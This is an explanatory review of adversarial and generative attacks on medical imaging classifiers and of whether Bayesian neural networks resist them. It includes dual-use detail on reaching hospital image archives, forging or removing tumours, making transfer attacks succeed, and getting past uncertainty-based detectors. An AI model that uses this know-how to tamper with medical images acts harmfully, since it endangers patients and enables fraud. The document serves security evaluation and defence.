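The comparison with PGD is weaker than it looks because the PGD attack was probably badly tuned. It lowered the AUROC of their undefended ResNet for atelectasis only from 0.76 to 0.75, and FGSM, normally the weaker attack, lowered it slightly more. Ma and colleagues had used PGD to reduce the AUROC of similar networks to zero with changes of one grey level. The comparison also lacks films that went through the generator with an ordinary prompt, so reconstruction alone might account for some of the generator attack's effect.

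The more valuable part of the study is that a clinician read the altered films. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of them in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the multi-disease task. So in the atelectasis task, nearly all the films on which the classifier changed its answer still looked the same to a doctor. In the multi-disease task, the classifier may have been right to change its answer on some of the films, about one in four, that the clinician also read differently. With only one reader, it is hard to know how many of those readings changed because of the attack and how many because of ordinary variation between readings.

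Pal and colleagues cite the shift towards foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) as a reason for broader tests. They and Deem and colleagues tested conventional convolutional networks, so neither study shows whether foundation models are any more robust.

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) deliberately changed the signs of disease. With a radiologist's help, they defined 17 signs that reports mention, such as a nodule, pleural fluid or an enlarged heart. They then swapped or added signs in the written reports for 3,590 films and used a diffusion model to generate new radiographs from the edited text. The seven networks they tested got 47.3% of images wrong when one sign of a disease was replaced with another sign of the same disease, and 88.2% when signs of a second disease were added.

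The second figure depends heavily on the scoring rule. A network counted as correct only if its top two labels were the original label and the added disease. If pneumonia was added to a healthy film, for example, those labels had to be "healthy" and "pneumonia". A network that ranked pneumonia first and another lung disease second would count as fooled, although a film with pneumonia is not healthy. The test set's 1,620 healthy films each produced four images with an added disease, and these images make up 56% of all the images behind the 88.2%.

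Whether such images count as adversarial examples depends on the right answer for the altered image, because an adversarial perturbation is supposed to make the model err. After a change of one grey level, the right answer is still the one for the original. Once the signs of disease change, the right answer may change too, and a good classifier should then change its output. Pal and colleagues set the more useful condition that the classifier's answer changes while the clinical reading does not, which a human reader has to check. By that standard, it is not a fair test to add pneumonia to a healthy film and still expect the answer "healthy". Replacing one sign of effusion with another is fair, provided that the generator really drew the new sign, but Rafferty and colleagues do not report having a reader check this.

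Altered disease signs can still cause harm. In 2018, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* explored using a neural network to add signs of cancer to mammograms or remove them. If someone erases a tumour and the classifier outputs "benign", that label is correct for the altered image but wrong for the patient. A radiologist could make the same mistake. Making the classifier more robust would not help, since the evidence is no longer in the image. The hospital would need a way to verify that the file is the one its scanner produced.

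## How realistic is such an attack in a hospital?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using an adversarial perturbation to fool an imaging classifier in clinical use. Laboratory results show that the attack works for someone with the right access and knowledge. How likely it is in practice depends on who would want to do it, whether they could get access to the image, and how much they could learn about the classifier. The most plausible attackers are probably people who already handle the images at work and gain from a particular result, because an outsider would first have to break in.

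### Who would gain

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that doctors and hospitals have a financial motive for such attacks. US insurers process billions of medical claims a year, and providers want those claims approved. Many providers practise upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed, and some doctors exaggerate anaesthesia times. Insurers use machine learning to detect these practices. Some of this behaviour is not clearly fraud. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in obese patients, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill for its component diseases, such as hypertension, instead. A doctor who follows this advice submits a truthful claim but still chooses the input to get the desired output.

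The paper then describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier labels its photograph malignant. A fraudster would first try sending a photograph of someone else's mole. If the insurer began checking that the photograph belonged to the patient, the fraudster would next add an invisible perturbation to the right photograph. A subtler option is to turn the camera to whatever angle produces the desired label, which a dermatologist could defend as ordinary practice. Rotation changes many pixels by a large amount, so the insurer could not tell whether a classifier resists this attack from its robust accuracy within a small perturbation budget.

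Companies testing drugs or devices could also have a motive. If a regulator accepted an algorithm's reading of scans as a measure of success, a company could add adversarial noise to the scans taken after treatment to make the treatment look effective. This seems the most plausible of the imaging scenarios, because the company would hold all the images and would probably know which algorithm would read them. A reviewer would also struggle to show that the algorithm was wrong in borderline cases, where doctors disagree about the diagnosis.

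Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, reported finding no insurer or regulator that used computer vision for approvals, and called the imaging attacks hypothetical. Since then, AI has moved further into payment decisions. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, described a Medicare pilot in which an 83-year-old man learned, after a third refusal, that AI had turned down part of his back treatment. Insurers are also strengthening their AI defences against synthetic fraud, according to Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*. Both developments intensify disputes over claims, but neither requires the scan-reading classifier that the imaging attack depends on.

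Outsiders might have other motives. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists faking an injury to claim insurance, sabotaging a competitor's research, demanding a ransom to reveal which scans are false, and planting a tumour in a politician's scan to force a resignation. Most of these plans require a doctor to believe the altered scan, so an invisible perturbation would be of little use unless someone acted on the classifier's output without looking at the image.

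### Reaching the image

A scanner's workstation sends each image across the hospital network to an archive, usually called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Radiologists' workstations retrieve images from the archive, and a classifier may too. Someone could alter an image in storage, in transit between these machines, or on the machine that displays or analyses it. Other departments, and sometimes partner clinics, can usually reach the archive too, so many people have some access.

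Some archives are open to the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers through a public search engine. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Someone who can view an image cannot necessarily replace it, but a security researcher has shown that some web portals allowed both.

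Mirsky and colleagues also ran a test in a working hospital, with its permission. They intercepted scans of a medical dummy on their way from a CT scanner and found the image data unencrypted. The supplier of the hospital's image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this internal traffic was not common practice. The test covered one hospital several years ago, so it does not show how many hospitals are exposed today.

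To see what someone with this access could do, the researchers trained two generative networks to fill in a small blanked-out block of a CT scan. One was trained on cancerous nodules and the other on tiny benign ones, so the first added cancer and the second removed it. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and gave a clean result to 94% of those with tumours removed.

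After learning about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of those with cancer added and 87% of those with cancer removed. These figures are imprecise because there were only five scans of each kind. The paper's results section gives slightly higher ones, 70% and 90%. The paper also states that a prize-winning lung cancer model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but its results table shows that the model still found cancer in four of the 30 scans with cancer removed. Crude forgery worked much less well. When the researchers automatically pasted real tumours into healthy scans, one radiologist identified all ten fakes, but also called three genuine scans fake.

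An adversarial perturbation would need the same access as these forgeries, but it may be harder to deliver. Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the altered image goes straight into the network, but their software first shrank chest radiographs to 256 by 256 pixels. A forged tumour survives shrinking, but tiny changes tuned to individual pixels may not, unless the attacker knows how the software prepares the image and allows for it.

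### What the attacker must know

Bortsova and colleagues studied transfer attacks by an attacker who can neither see the target model's weights nor submit test images to it. They used fundus photographs, chest radiographs and microscope images of lymph nodes, with two common architectures, Inception V3 and DenseNet-121. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about two and a half grey levels. When the pixels of a perturbation that size were randomly shuffled, it changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern rather than the amount of noise.

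The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over the two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and the two architectures. "Pretrained" means trained first on ImageNet. In every row, the target and substitute were trained on the same medical images.

| Target and substitute | Fundus | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target trained from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
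| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both from scratch, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from scratch, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Pretrained target, substitute from scratch, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

On fundus photographs, an attacker who correctly guesses that the target is pretrained, and uses a pretrained substitute with the same architecture, can completely reverse the target's ranking of patients. With a substitute trained from scratch, the same attack only lowers the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.80. Shared pretraining also helped the attacker on chest radiographs, but it hindered the attacker on lymph node images when the architectures matched. Pretraining had not improved the lymph node classifiers. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep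 more of what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful for the medical task, and that keeping the same features makes them fail on the same perturbed images.

In earlier studies of transferred attacks on medical classifiers, the attacker could train on exactly the same images as the target. The next table shows results without that advantage, for networks trained from scratch.

| Substitute's training images | Fundus | Chest | Lymph node |
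|---|---|---|---|
| Same images as the target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different images, about as many | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different images, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different images, half as many, and a different architecture | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Even here, all the images for each task came from a single collection, so an attacker with data from another hospital and another make of scanner would probably do worse still. But keeping the data private does not fully protect a classifier. The performance of a pretrained fundus classifier that had learned from only a tenth of the usual training images fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when it was attacked through a pretrained substitute of the same architecture, although the two had no medical images in common. The version trained from scratch fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a classifier that weak would be of little use to a clinic.

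Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems disclose less about the design and consider avoiding popular architectures, public datasets and pretraining. They would keep the evaluation methods public, and they accept that some accuracy may be lost. That loss can be large. Dropping pretraining lowered the AUROC of the full-size fundus classifiers by 0.08, and such a loss would affect every patient, whether or not an attack occurred. Secrecy also doesn't stop an employee who already has the model, and it is less effective against someone who can submit many images and see the outputs.

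### Would anyone notice?

A radiologist cannot see a well-made perturbation but may notice its effect. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that an expert may easily catch this kind of attack, because the classifier's answer no longer matches what the image plainly shows. This requires someone to read the image, which autonomous diagnostic AI does not; the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system in 2018. Selective prediction would also leave a confident wrong answer, like those in the first clinical tests, unchecked.

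Zhou and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the attacker changes the visible signs of disease. They trained a classifier on mammograms from a cohort of 1,284 women, then used generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from cancerous ones. The alterations changed the classifier's answer on 251 of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly, or 69.1%. Removal worked on 42 of 44 images and insertion on 209 of 319.

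Five breast imaging specialists then tried to tell real mammograms from altered ones. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The best reader, who caught 71%, also called 6% of the real images fake. Tampering would be rare, and if one mammogram in 10,000 were forged, that reader would raise about 600 false alarms and still have a 29% chance of missing the forgery. Showing the readers 100 pairs of real and altered images did not reliably help. One reader's detection rate rose from 35% to 51% with little loss in recognizing real images. Another's rose from 51% to 65%, but recognition of real images fell from 65% to 49%. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting fakes.

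The test was also easier for the readers than clinical work would be, because they were asked directly whether each image was real. In the CT study, when the three radiologists had not been told about tampering, only one mentioned anything odd, which was some noise around a single removed tumour.

Forgery has become easier since then. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used general-purpose image generators with no medical training. Four radiologists recognised as synthetic 56% of the radiographs generated from text alone, but only 34% of those generated from a real normal film. They wrongly called about 8% of genuine films synthetic. Experience may not help much. A separate study of 17 radiologists found no link between years in practice and skill at spotting synthetic X-rays, according to the Radiological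 Society of North America's release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

### Attackers and everyday faults

In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. In August 2026 Pal and colleagues still wrote that a realistic attack could "theoretically" happen, and left transfer between institutions to future work. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review that covers synthetic radiographs, found that the evidence on diagnostic risks came mainly from controlled evaluations, not from demonstrated harm to patients. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) asserts that cyberattacks, including adversarial ones, increasingly target radiological images, but names no case.

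The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that they are rare than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. A successful perturbation looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis, and a hospital could prove otherwise only if it had kept a trustworthy copy of the original image. Still, if the attack were common and profitable, a fraud investigation would probably have uncovered it by now.

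Sceptics have a good explanation for the lack of cases, which is that attackers have simpler options. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said that there are "a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". There are also easier ways to cause physical harm. Someone who can rewrite files in the archive could delete a scan, swap two patients' images or lock the whole system for ransom, without any knowledge of machine learning. Finlayson also thought malicious attacks on diagnoses unlikely, noting that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade but few seemed motivated to do it. Hospitals can also block many of these attacks with ordinary measures such as encryption, software updates, tighter access and digital signatures on images.

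Every hospital replaces scanners, and patients move during exposures every week. Neither change requires an attacker with a motive and access. When Finlayson listed the ways medical AI might fail, dataset shift (a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on) came first, and adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern. On frequency alone, the sceptics are surely right that blur, noise and new equipment deserve attention before attackers.

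Finlayson argues in his FAQ that worst-case tests are worth running even if nobody ever attacks the system. A diagnosis should not depend on changes that no doctor can see. If it does, the network has learned to rely on features that have little to do with the disease, and those features can change unpredictably even without an attack.

This is a good reason to run the tests, but they don't predict everyday failures. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues themselves say that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, so a hospital has to measure natural corruption separately.

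The frequency argument is also limited because attacks, unlike scanner faults, might become more common if they are profitable, and someone who finds a perturbation that works can reuse it. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could alter the input undetected. Radiologists who use a classifier for a second opinion in their own hospital will usually have no such motive. But if a classifier's output determines whether the clinics that submit images get paid, those clinics could easily have both the motive and the opportunity.

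## Why might a Bayesian neural network be expected to resist attack?

Researchers have given two reasons. The detection argument is that the networks inside a BNN will make different predictions for an attacked image, so its uncertainty will rise and a person can check the case. The gradient argument is that averaging over those networks cancels the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow, so the attack fails and the diagnosis stays correct. Both arguments hold for an idealised BNN, but the BNNs that people can build for radiographs fall short of that ideal in ways that affect both arguments.

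### The detection argument

An image of 50,176 pixels is a point in a space with 50,176 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Radiographs occupy a thin region called the data manifold, which researchers picture as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface changes features such as the patient's build or heart size. Training controls what a network does on the surface, but the network has to extrapolate everywhere else.

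Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial perturbations push an image off the surface. The networks in a BNN should disagree there, and their disagreement should reveal the attack. Disagreement substitutes for a direct measurement of distance to the surface, which is difficult because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images look alike.

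The argument concerns epistemic uncertainty, so the alarm should use mutual information. An alarm based on total entropy would also flag many unaltered but ambiguous images, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Smith and Gal showed the difference by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced a double exposure unlike any training image. Blending the digits' compressed forms inside an autoencoder, a network that reduces images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, produced plausible in-between digits. Entropy rose in both cases, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the double exposures.

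Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, had already reported that uncertainty rose as FGSM lowered the accuracy of four kinds of BNN on handwritten digits. Gal and Smith (2018) then turned the idea into a proof in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They define an adversarial example as an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. For a two-class task, where a prediction counts as confident if one class gets a probability above 0.9, the proof runs as follows.

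1. The idealised BNN gives every training image a probability of 1 for the correct class. It does the same for every version of the image that differs only in ways irrelevant to the label, such as a small shift to one side.
2. The output changes continuously with the pixels. Each of these images therefore has a small ball of neighbours around it on which the BNN is still confident and correct.
3. Outside all the balls, by assumption, the mutual information is above 0.47 bits. Total entropy can never be lower than mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above 0.9.
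4. Every possible image is either inside a ball, where the BNN is right, or outside, where it is not confident.

Step 3 assumes most of what the proof is meant to show, and Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a BNN exists. Step 1's condition about irrelevant changes is also demanding. They included it because other researchers had trained a network on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space and still found misclassified points on the spheres. Adversarial examples can therefore lie on the data manifold. If the network's design makes it ignore rotation, one training point per sphere covers all the others. But nobody can list every change to a radiograph that leaves the diagnosis the same, let alone build them into a network.

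### The gradient argument

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) gives a different argument, in four steps, that does not depend on anyone looking at the uncertainty.

1. With enough width and enough data, every network in the posterior gives the right output everywhere on the data manifold. Moving along the surface changes the output only where the true answer changes.
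2. Any weakness must therefore lie in directions that point off the surface. If the data filled the whole space around an image, there would be no such directions and nothing for a gradient attack to exploit.
3. Networks that agree on the surface can slope in any direction off it. For each network whose output rises in some off-surface direction, there is a mirror-image network that gives the same outputs on the surface and falls at the same rate in that direction.
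4. The training data cannot favour either of the two. If the posterior gives them equal weight, their slopes cancel in the average.

A two-pixel example shows the cancellation. Suppose both pixels of every real image are equally bright, so the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and an image is abnormal if the pixels are brighter than 0.5. Consider networks with the score

s = x₁ + x₂ − 1 + a(x₁ − x₂)

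where a positive score means "abnormal". The last term is zero for every real image, so every value of a fits the data perfectly. Now take an abnormal image with both pixels at 0.60. With a budget of ε = 0.05, the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

| Network | Score at (0.60, 0.60) | Score at (0.55, 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| a = 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| a = −5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.2 |

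The attack flips the first network's diagnosis but does not affect the average. The average gradient points along the line, so an attacker who follows it can only darken both pixels together. With this budget, the score falls to 0.1, which is still abnormal. To change the diagnosis, the attacker would have to darken both pixels below 0.5, and such an image really is normal. The two networks also disagree sharply about the altered image, so the detection argument holds too in this ideal case.

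The mirror-image networks are not enough by themselves, because the posterior must also give both sides the same total weight. Carbone and colleagues relied on an uninformative prior, one that spreads its weight widely, to ensure this. In a later paper by the same team, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and supply a proof. For every image x on the data manifold,

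⟨∇⊥f(x, w)⟩ = 0

Here f is the network's output, ∇⊥ is the part of its gradient at right angles to the manifold, and the angle brackets mean the average over the posterior. The theorem has four assumptions:

- the network is infinitely wide;
- the prior on each weight is an independent Gaussian (bell curve);
- the average is over the exact posterior;
- the data manifold is a linear subspace, which means it is flat and any weighted sum of two images on it is also on it.

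The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new image x and each training image xᵢ. In the simplest case, the similarity depends only on the dot product x·xᵢ, the sum of the products of matching pixels. If x moves in a direction v at right angles to the subspace containing the training images, each dot product changes at the rate v·xᵢ, which is zero. The average prediction therefore has no slope in the direction v. The similarity functions of real network designs are more complicated, but the same step works for them, and the result extends to classification.

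The theorem holds for any amount of training data, but it covers only the off-surface part of the gradient. The part along the surface disappears only if the BNN is accurate everywhere on the surface, so the argument also depends on having a great deal of data.

### Approximating the posterior

Both arguments assume that the BNN averages over the true posterior, but every practical BNN uses an approximation. There are three common ones.

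Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sample networks from the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are settings that fit well. In each round, HMC gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion in many small steps, using gradients computed on the whole training set. It then applies a test to accept or reject the end point, which corrects for errors in the simulation. With unlimited time, the samples would follow the exact posterior.

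The problem with HMC is the time it takes. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran it on 512 specialised processors for a 20-layer network and small photographs. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they did not propose the method for practical use. Even with this much computation, the samples may not have covered the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that separate runs gave similar predictions for most test images, but *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that accuracy on corrupted images differed by up to 8% between runs from the same experiment.

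Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the means and spreads to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the posterior. This divergence heavily penalises including weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, but only lightly penalises leaving out likely ones. The approximation therefore tends to settle around one group of good solutions and understate the uncertainty.

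Monte Carlo dropout is a form of variational inference with an even cruder distribution, in which only the choice of dropped units is random. Developers often restrict this randomness further. When Smith and Gal adapted a large pretrained network to tell cats from dogs, they used dropout only in the part they retrained. All the sampled networks therefore shared the same early layers, so a perturbation that misled those layers would mislead every sample.

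The usual networks for radiographs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, have roughly 7 million and 25 million weights. Variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout can handle networks of this size. According to Feng and colleagues, full HMC is limited in practice to a few hundred thousand weights, although Carbone and colleagues used it on a simple network with about 1.8 million.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers are wrong to keep dismissing sampling as too slow. Newer methods start from networks already trained in the ordinary way, run many searches in parallel and typically skip HMC's accept-or-reject test. Sampling then takes about as long as the initial training. They list results for image classifiers with 11, 22 and 73 million weights, in which sampling matched or beat deep ensembles or other strong baselines. The number of weights is therefore no longer a good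 reason to rule out sampling for radiographs, though these classifiers sorted everyday photographs, not medical images.

It is harder to know whether the samples represent the posterior. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that sampling with millions of weights is feasible, but that a run can look settled when it would need exponentially longer to reach other parts of the posterior. Whether a method is called Bayesian is also not a reliable guide to how well it approximates the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles, which many people consider non-Bayesian, gave predictions closer to HMC's than standard variational inference did.

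### Does the gradient really cancel?

The assumption of a flat manifold fails for radiographs, because averaging two patients' films gives a blurred double exposure that no scanner would produce. The proof also needs a direction at right angles to every training image. Detector noise makes each film slightly different in every pixel, so a training set with more than 50,176 films of 224 by 224 pixels will normally leave no such direction. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces, because for many Gaussian processes only nearby training images influence a prediction. That is plausible, but they have not proved it. Carbone and colleagues concede that there is no rigorous way to measure how close a real BNN is to the ideal limit.

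A poor approximation to the posterior can remove the cancellation altogether. If the approximation in the two-pixel example included only networks with *a* near 5, their slopes would all point the same way, and averaging them would give no protection. Variational inference is prone to covering only one side of the posterior in this way.

Even with accurate sampling, a smaller version of the same problem remains, because a working BNN averages a limited number of networks. The theorem makes the average slope zero, but the slopes of the individual networks still vary. If a has a standard deviation of 5 and the BNN averages ten networks, their mean a will typically be about 1.6 away from zero. An attacker with a copy of those ten networks can use the remaining gradient. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so shrinking the gradient a thousandfold makes no difference if the signs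 are still correct.

The attacker can also choose a different gradient. Carbone and colleagues' argument concerns the average of the networks' separate loss gradients. A BNN's diagnosis comes from the averaged probability, so it makes more sense to attack the loss of that average. Feng and colleagues point out that this is the stronger attack for the usual losses. Rawat and colleagues' formula for the gradient of the averaged prediction gives more weight to networks that assign the correct class a higher probability. The two gradients point the same way when all the networks assign the correct class the same probability, as they do on the manifold in the ideal limit, but they can differ elsewhere.

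More fundamentally, a zero gradient at an image does not mean that nearby images are safe. Suppose every network in the two-pixel example also has the term −50(x₁ − x₂)². The term and its gradient are zero along the line, so the networks still fit the data perfectly and the average gradient there does not change. At (0.55, 0.65), however, the term lowers every score by 0.5, so the average falls from 0.2 to −0.3. An attacker could find this error without knowing about the term, either by starting PGD from a random point near the image, where the gradient is not zero, or by using a search that only compares outputs. Bortolussi and colleagues limit their guarantee to gradient-based attacks for this reason.

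Carbone and colleagues reported that real BNNs withstood such attacks on simple images. Feng and colleagues accept the theory for the infinite limit, but they traced the reported robustness to faulty attacks.

Better approximations of the posterior might not be enough. Bayesian linear regression has no approximation error, because its posterior can be computed exactly. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) found that, in this setting, a posterior that includes the attack in the model's loss was consistently more robust than the ordinary one. Linear regression is much simpler than a deep network, but the result suggests that exact Bayesian averaging alone does not make a model as robust as it could be.

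### Will the networks really disagree?

The detection argument works only if uncertainty rises very quickly as an image leaves the data manifold, because changing each pixel by one grey level is enough to fool an ordinary classifier. But random noise of one grey level moves the image just as far. If uncertainty depended only on distance, a detector would either miss the attack or flag ordinary scanner noise. To separate the two, the networks' predictions must disagree more in the attacker's direction than in random ones, and nothing in the argument guarantees this. Rawat and colleagues found that uncertainty behaved much the same under FGSM and random noise.

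Smith and Gal point out that an attack aimed only at producing a confident error also tends to reduce the uncertainty that could reveal it. If the attack raises the averaged probability of a wrong class to 0.99, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the mutual information cannot be higher than that.

Whether such confident errors exist depends on how well the approximation covers the posterior. Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a Monte Carlo dropout network for handwritten digits and found "holes", regions far from any training image where the network confidently classified nonsense. Gal and Smith proposed an attack that finds these holes without gradients, by querying the network across a grid of generated images and keeping the confidently classified images furthest from the training data. HMC had fewer holes, and combining several dropout networks filled some of them. Gal and Smith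 interpret the holes as a failure of dropout rather than of the Bayesian approach. This seems right for the nonsense images, but it leaves open what happens when a real radiograph is changed by one grey level.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) argues that disagreement between a large network's predictions may not capture all of its epistemic uncertainty, because so many different weight settings produce the same output. For example, swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. The evidence on detection is mixed. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), epistemic measures were worse than total or aleatoric ones at detecting FGSM images but better at detecting PGD images. If the detection argument were right, epistemic measures should have done better in both cases.

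An attacker who knows that disagreement between the networks is used to detect attacks can search for images on which they all give the same wrong answer. A stronger attack can also evade detection more often, even if it isn't designed to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a dropout detector caught 96% of the digits altered by two earlier attacks, but only 75% of those altered by a stronger one.

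## Do Bayesian neural networks resist attack when they are tested properly?

On the evidence so far, they do not. When researchers set up the attack correctly, BNNs misclassify handwritten digits and small photographs about as often as ordinary networks do, and their uncertainty scores are usually lower for attacked images than for clean ones. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2024 by finding mistakes in the code behind three earlier claims of robustness, correcting it and repeating the tests, then training and attacking BNNs of their own. In one partial exception, the uncertainty from an HMC-trained network still gave some warning. None of these experiments used medical images.

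### The experiments that suggested robustness

Smith and Gal tested detection with their cats-and-dogs network, running each photograph through it 20 times with dropout on. The task was to distinguish attacked photographs from a mixture of unaltered ones and ones with random noise. Against an iterative attack similar to PGD, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 with a budget of 5 grey levels and 0.71 with 10. Entropy had an AUROC of only 0.07, so by that measure the network's predictions were nearly always more certain for attacked photographs than for the others.

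Smith and Gal wrote that dropout networks were harder to attack than ordinary ones, but their results suggest the opposite. With the smaller budget, the iterative attack changed the label on 90% of images when dropout was on and 76% when it was off. Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

Carbone and colleagues tested whether BNNs still classified images correctly under attack. They attacked 500 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The attack budget was 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down at random by the full budget. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

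| Images and method | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either attack, which usually means the attacks are broken. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, leaving the attacks nothing to follow. But the random changes were within the same budget, so the HMC network's accuracy against the worst perturbation could be at most 85.0% on MNIST. Accuracy under PGD was 97.0% because PGD failed to find more damaging perturbations that existed.

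### Errors in the code

All the code that Feng and colleagues examined applied the softmax function twice. Standard attack software takes a network's raw scores and converts them to probabilities with softmax, but a BNN has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. Suppose a network gives the true digit a probability of 1 and the other nine digits 0. A second softmax turns the 1 into 0.23. If the attack then moves all the probability to a wrong digit, the true digit's probability after the second softmax falls only to 0.085. With one softmax, the loss could rise from zero without limit. The second confines it to between 1.46 and 2.46, which flattens the gradient that the attack follows.

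Two other mistakes affected the cats-and-dogs test. Smith and Gal's code left the network's batch normalisation layers in training mode, and it processed the clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. These layers rescale the signals inside the network. During training they use the average and spread of the current batch of images, but afterwards they should use fixed values. The detector may therefore have been responding to differences between batches, which would not be available for a single image.

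The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values at 1, although the scale ran to 255. This erased nearly all the detail and made the noisy images look alike, and the network's epistemic uncertainty about them was very low. The detector was supposed to accept these images, so the mistake made mutual information look like a better detector. These two errors probably mattered more here than the double softmax. With only two classes, a second softmax shortens the gradient of a prediction without changing its direction, and attacks that use only the gradient's sign don't depend on its length.

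In Carbone and colleagues' experiments, some of the gradients vanished because the networks produced very large scores, which led to rounding. If the top score is 110 above all the others, the other classes' probabilities are too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer rounds them to 0 and the top probability to 1, so the calculated gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. This looks like the cancellation that the theory predicts, but averaging over networks doesn't cause it. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the perturbation, then tested the resulting image on the original network. This is a fair test because an attacker can compute a perturbation in any way that works.

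The last error was to average the networks' losses instead of using the loss of their average prediction. Suppose one network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The attacker wants to lower their average, which is 0.50. If p is the probability of the true class, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p. Averaging the two losses therefore gives the second network's gradient 99 times the weight of the first's (1/0.01 versus 1/0.99), so the attack concentrates on the network it has already fooled. The loss of the average prediction is −ln((p₁ + p₂)/2), and its gradient weights both networks equally.

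The next table compares two changes the attacker could make.

| Change | Average probability of the true class | Rise in the average loss | Rise in the loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network, from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 0.50 to 0.495 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
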